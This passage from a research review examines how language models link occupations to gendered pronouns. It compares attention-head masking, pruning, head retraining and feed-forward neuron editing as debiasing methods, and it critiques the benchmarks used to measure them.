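|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female jobs | 60% | 60% |

The vector depended on the job and hardly at all on whether the sentence was about a man or a woman. Attention lets the model copy the gender from the subject to the job title, but the model had apparently not learned to do so in a form that this classifier can detect.

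The model could still choose the right pronoun later in the text, because it could read the gender from "Zij" without changing the vector for "plumber". Klein and colleagues examined only the final layer and did not test the model's predictions. The model was also trained on very little text. On RUFF, several English masked language models were good at reusing a pronoun that the text had introduced, so Klein and colleagues' result doesn't apply to BERT-like models in general.

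### Training in formal reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could first work out whom each pronoun refers to. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) tests whether practice on mathematics, code and logic helps with this. It compares six models with versions that the company DeepSeek trained further on 800,000 examples written by its reasoning model R1. Three quarters of these examples were formal problems. It tests both versions on three coreference datasets and three datasets on reusing a stated pronoun, including RUFF with no distractor and with one.

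Accuracy rose on all six datasets, by an average of 31% relative to the original models, so a score of 40% would become about 52%. Where Gautam could calculate a baseline for random guessing, most models still scored only slightly above it.

The gain may have little to do with formal reasoning. Five of the six original models had no instruction tuning and often failed to answer the question until the extra training taught them to. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, was already instruction-tuned. It improved less on coreference and became worse at reusing a stated pronoun when there was no distractor. Gautam also compared the Qwen models with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning helped more than DeepSeek's training with reusing a stated pronoun but less with coreference, so DeepSeek's training seems to have taught those models something beyond following instructions.

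Written reasoning could also change which pronoun is most recent. If the model first writes that the technician uses "they", a head that copies the latest pronoun would help instead of causing a mistake. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

Gautam read the reasoning behind 116 answers that had changed from wrong to right and judged 78% plausible. Some of the models' reasoning relied on gender stereotypes about names and occupations. Such reasoning can lead to the right answer when the person fits the stereotype, but it would fail for a technician who doesn't.

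## Removing attention heads and editing weights to reduce the stereotype

If certain attention heads produce the stereotype, switching them off should weaken it. Switching off every head would also weaken it, but the model would no longer write sensible text. Researchers therefore also measure how much an edit harms the model's general ability, and compare the effect of switching off the chosen heads with that of switching off random ones.

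The usual measure of harm to the model is perplexity, the exponential of its average loss on ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

### Masking heads with high bias scores

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, gave each of the 144 heads in BERT-base a bias score. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off, and calculated a derivative:

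bias score = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures whether a model's vectors for stereotypically female words, including some occupations, are closer than its vectors for stereotypically male words to the vectors for words such as "she" and "woman". A SEAT value of zero means the two groups are equally close. If an attention head has a positive bias score, turning it down slightly would reduce the association.

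Most heads scored close to zero, and 45 had positive scores. Yang and colleagues then masked different sets of heads, meaning that they set m to 0:

| Heads masked in BERT-base | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the most negative scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
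| 45 random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

(Pseudo-perplexity is a version of perplexity for masked language models.)

Masking three heads reduced the association by about 10% with little harm to the model, while masking three random heads did not reduce it, so the three chosen heads do seem to contribute. But masking the other 42 heads with positive scores as well brought no further reduction, so about 90% of the association must come from the remaining heads or from other parts of the model. The scores may also predict the effect of masking many heads poorly, because a derivative describes a small change to one head while the others stay the same.

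In one high-scoring head from the same study, the normalised attention weight between "emotional" and "women" was 0.0167, and fell to 0.0073 when "men" replaced "women". In a test on 500 sentences, heads with positive scores gave stereotypical pairs more weight on average than the swapped pairs, while the other heads showed no significant difference. These results show that the weights vary with the stereotype, but not how much they affect predictions.

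SEAT compares vectors, so Yang and colleagues also tested BERT's predictions. They measured, for example, whether BERT linked "she" more with family and "he" more with careers. Masking the top ten heads left this score unchanged at 1.39, and masking all 45 raised it to 1.57. For the link between gender and mathematics or the arts, masking ten heads lowered the score from 1.23 to 0.86, and masking all 45 lowered it to 0.99. None of these three tests concerned occupations. Yang and colleagues also scored heads in GPT-2 and Llama 2, but they masked heads only in BERT.

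The earlier *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Ma, Scheible and colleagues, 2023) used datasets of stereotypical sentences to choose the heads. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of each model to recognise stereotypes. They added the model's heads back one at a time in random order, recorded how much each head improved the classifier's accuracy, and averaged each head's improvement over 250 orders. This average estimates the head's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors that interact.

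In six models, about 15% to 30% of the heads accounted for most of the model's ability to recognise stereotypes, and the researchers proposed permanently removing, or pruning, these heads to reduce bias. However, a head that helps the model recognise a stereotype may not cause the model to use it, and could even help the model avoid it. Ma and colleagues do report that the heads important for recognition also favoured stereotypical sentences. The ranking of heads varied between datasets, so pruning guided by one dataset may miss heads that matter on another.

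### Searching for combinations of heads

If two heads carry the same information, removing either may have little effect while removing both has a large effect. Scoring heads individually can miss this joint effect, but testing every combination is impossible. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ possible combinations, and each takes about 13 minutes to test.

Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, trained two small networks to predict the bias and perplexity of a pruned model from the list of missing heads. For Llama 2, they measured 27,493 pruned versions to provide the training examples. The small networks can evaluate a combination in a third of a millisecond, which makes a long search possible. The search begins with a random set of heads and adds or removes one at a time to minimise:

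cost = ε × bias + (1 − ε) × perplexity

Here ε sets the relative importance of bias, and both quantities are rescaled predictions. The search sometimes accepts a worse set, especially early on, so that it does not get stuck (a method known as simulated annealing). The researchers then pruned the best set from the real model and measured the result:

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Best random pruning: bias / perplexity |
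|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 | 0.288 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 0.333 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.402 | 0.255 | 43.6 | 52.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 | 0.241 | 35.6 | 41.9 | 0.168 / 54 million |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 | 0.285 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 0.406 / 17.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 | 0.264 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 | 0.316 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 0.377 / 9.5 |

The largest reduction in the bias score was about 41%, in GPT-J. But the score has little to do with occupations. Dasu and colleagues had the models continue prompts about different gender groups, such as transgender and non-binary people, and used a classifier to rate how toxic the text was. The score adds up the differences between each group's toxicity and the average. A model that always described nurses as women and engineers as men could still score zero if its text about each group was rated equally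 toxic.

A damaged model can also get a good bias score, because meaningless text is not very toxic about anyone. A randomly pruned GPT-Neo with a perplexity of 54 million has the lowest bias in the table. In GPT-2, the best random pruning reduced bias three quarters as much as the search did, although it raised perplexity more. In Llama 2, it reduced bias only about a quarter as much as the search did, so the choice of heads mattered more.

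Pruning heads to reduce gender bias also lowered the bias scores for race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. The pruned heads may therefore affect toxic language in general, in which case the experiment reveals little about how "nurse" leads to "she".

### Retraining selected heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, retrained attention heads instead of removing them. They first used three methods to look for the heads in GPT-2 small that affect the pronoun after prompts such as "The nurse said that". Five heads were in the top ten of all three methods, and most of the selected heads were in the last four layers.

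Vig and colleagues' highest-ranked heads were in layers 4 and 5 of the same model, but their experiment tested how the model interprets a pronoun already in the prompt. Chintam and colleagues replaced each head's whole output at the point where the model predicts the pronoun. Different heads may be involved in interpreting a pronoun and predicting one.

The researchers then trained either the selected heads or other parts of the model on about 26,000 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The three bias scores below give the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotypical version, so 0.50 means no overall preference:

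| Parts retrained | Perplexity | Occupation templates | WinoBias Type 2 | CrowS-Pairs (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 10 selected heads (best method) | 27.8 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 10 random heads | 27.7 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Last 4 attention layers | 26.7 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Whole model | 34.2 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Removing the selected heads reduced the stereotype more than removing random heads did on the occupation templates and CrowS-Pairs, with almost the same harm to the model's performance. On WinoBias, removing random heads worked slightly better. Whether it helps to choose the heads carefully therefore depends on the benchmark.

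The improvements were also small. On the occupation templates, the model still preferred the stereotypical pronoun in 81% of cases. Retraining the whole model helped even less, so these results don't show that the remaining stereotype is outside these heads. The new sentences may have been too few or too different from the test prompts. The scores also don't measure how strong each preference is.

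Chintam and colleagues also mention that, in research on factual knowledge, the locations found by causal tracing did not predict which edits would succeed. Whether an edit succeeds is therefore weak evidence about whether the edited component was the source of the behaviour.

### Editing feed-forward neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward layer has an activation, a single number, and an output vector. The layer multiplies the vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If a positive activation makes "she" more likely, a negative one makes it less likely.

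*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) compares the prompts "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a" in the original seven-billion-parameter Llama. A neuron in layer 20 that promotes "herself" and "woman" had an activation of 1.09 for the nurse prompt and −0.03 for the guard prompt. A neuron in layer 11 with a similar output had activations of 0.15 and −0.04. Part of an attention head in layer 18 promotes "himself" when its activation is positive, and its activation was −0.41 for the nurse prompt and 0.38 for the guard prompt.

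They conclude that neurons in the lower layers respond to the occupation, attention carries this signal to the last word, and later neurons use it to make "woman" or "man" more likely. If so, an edit at any step could block the signal. Switching off the attention head would then reduce the stereotype even if the association came entirely from the feed-forward neurons before it.

Associations from gender to occupation can also involve particular neurons. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes a neuron in layer 19 that promotes the names of professions. Its activation was 3.39 after "A woman works as a" but only 0.14 after "A man works as a".

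Neurons that contribute to a gendered prediction can also be essential for other tasks. Yu and Ananiadou found two such neurons in layer 2, which are active at the start-of-text marker, before the model reads about a nurse. Switching off both reduced the model's accuracy on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5%, and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%, with errors such as answering "3+5=" with 1.

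To avoid such damage, Yu and Ananiadou chose neurons by combining their direct effect on the output with the effect of switching them off. They report that this reduced gender bias in five models without harming their original abilities. However, their test compares sentences such as "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman", and the male version was more predictable for Llama for 80% of professions and 87% of colours. Much of the measured bias is therefore a general tendency to favour male words. An edit could improve the score by making "woman" more likely everywhere, without narrowing the gap between nurses and engineers.

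### Attention or other parts?

The evidence doesn't show that editing attention works better than editing other parts of the model. Cai and colleagues' edits to the feed-forward layers of GPT-J narrowed the average gap between "he" and "she" by about two thirds, while the fall in Chintam and colleagues' experiment was from 84% to 81%. These results are not comparable, because a gap can shrink by two thirds without changing which pronoun the model prefers. The studies also used different models and editing methods.

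Chintam and colleagues tested edits to different components of the same model. One of their search methods selected feed-forward layers and embeddings as well as attention heads. Retraining all of these components gave a score of 0.81 on the occupation templates, barely better than the 0.82 from retraining the selected heads alone, and it raised perplexity from 27.6 to 32.9. This is not a fair test of attention against feed-forward layers, because the larger edit changed many more parameters and no version retrained the feed-forward layers alone.

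### Neurons shared by "nurse" and "woman"

A good edit should weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" but leave the link between "woman" and "she" intact. Veloso and Schütze tested both links in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B with their benchmark, GKnow.

They first looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce at least 80% of a model's performance on a task. In Llama, the circuit for prompts such as "The nurse identifies as" also fully reproduced the model's performance on prompts such as "She identifies as". The model seems to use many of the same connections to guess a nurse's gender and to work out the gender of someone the text calls "she".

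Next, they ranked individual feed-forward neurons by their contribution to stereotypical answers. For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effects on the probability of the answer. They then switched off the top neurons and compared three possible answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). These are the average probabilities for Llama:

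| Prompts | Neurons off | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype (nurse) | 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotype (nurse) | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Word meaning (woman) | 0 | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Word meaning (woman) | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The edit reduced stereotypical answers from 67.7% to 47.0%, but it also made the opposite gender less likely, because the probability moved to the neutral words. The ratio of expected to opposite answers fell only from 2.3 to 2.0. For words such as "woman", the same ratio fell by about half, from 12.8 to 6.5. By this measure, the edit weakened the model's knowledge of what words mean more than it weakened its stereotypes.

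A neutral answer is often the best one for a nurse whose gender is unknown, so the shift towards "they" has some value. But a developer who wanted that result would have to accept that the model gets a woman's gender wrong more often.

Veloso and Schütze did more damage in OLMo when they replaced the activations of 50 neurons with their averages instead of with zero. The probability of the stereotypical answer fell by 14 percentage points, while the probability of the correct answer for gendered words fell by 33, from 90.1% to 57.5%.

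Switching off 50 random neurons in Llama had no significant effect. Veloso and Schütze also switched off 50 neurons that were important only for stereotypical prompts, and this barely changed the results. The neurons that matter most for the stereotype are therefore largely ones that the model also uses for the meanings of words. However, the neurons unique to the stereotype may have had lower scores, which would also help explain their small effect.

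Stereotypes and factual gender have to share some components near the end of the network, because the model raises the logit of the same word, "she", whether the subject is a nurse or a woman. In layer 31 of OLMo, for example, one neuron affects words such as "she" and "her" and is important for pronouns after gendered nouns, first names and stereotyped occupations. An edit to the vector for "nurse", before the signals combine, might avoid the problem. The GKnow results are evidence only against switching off the highest-ranked neurons.

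Another obstacle is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for changing models from the inside. One remedy is to train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, and then edit those features instead of neurons.

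### From benchmarks to free text

A lower score on one benchmark often does not carry over to another. When Veloso and Schütze switched off 50 neurons in Llama, the average probability of the stereotypical answer fell by 21 points on GKnow. On 104 gender examples from StereoSet, it fell only from 65.3% to 62.6%, which was not statistically significant.

Free text is harder still, because the model can mention gender at any point. When Veloso and Schütze switched off five neurons in OLMo, personal pronouns among the ten most likely next words after stereotypical prompts fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. A model edited this way might introduce the nurse's pronoun a few words later. A test of only the next word would then show an improvement that a reader of the whole story would not notice.

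Greedy decoding can hide an improvement. If an edit reduces the odds of "she" over "he" after "nurse" from 4:1 to 2:1, the model still writes "she" every time.

Edits inside a model can change what it writes, and Ahsan and colleagues used them to change female workers into male ones in generated text. But this is easier than making the gender in that text depend less on the occupation. Dasu and colleagues evaluated longer generated texts for toxicity rather than bias, while Chintam and colleagues' bias tests scored prepared sentences and single pronouns.

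A convincing test would have the original and edited models write stories about many occupations with the same decoding settings, then compare the overall share of women and how much that share differs between occupations. Some prompts should also state the worker's gender, because some heads copy a stated pronoun and correct the model's default. An edit that damages these heads could look harmless after "The nurse said that" but still make the model call an engineer "he" when the prompt has already called her "she".
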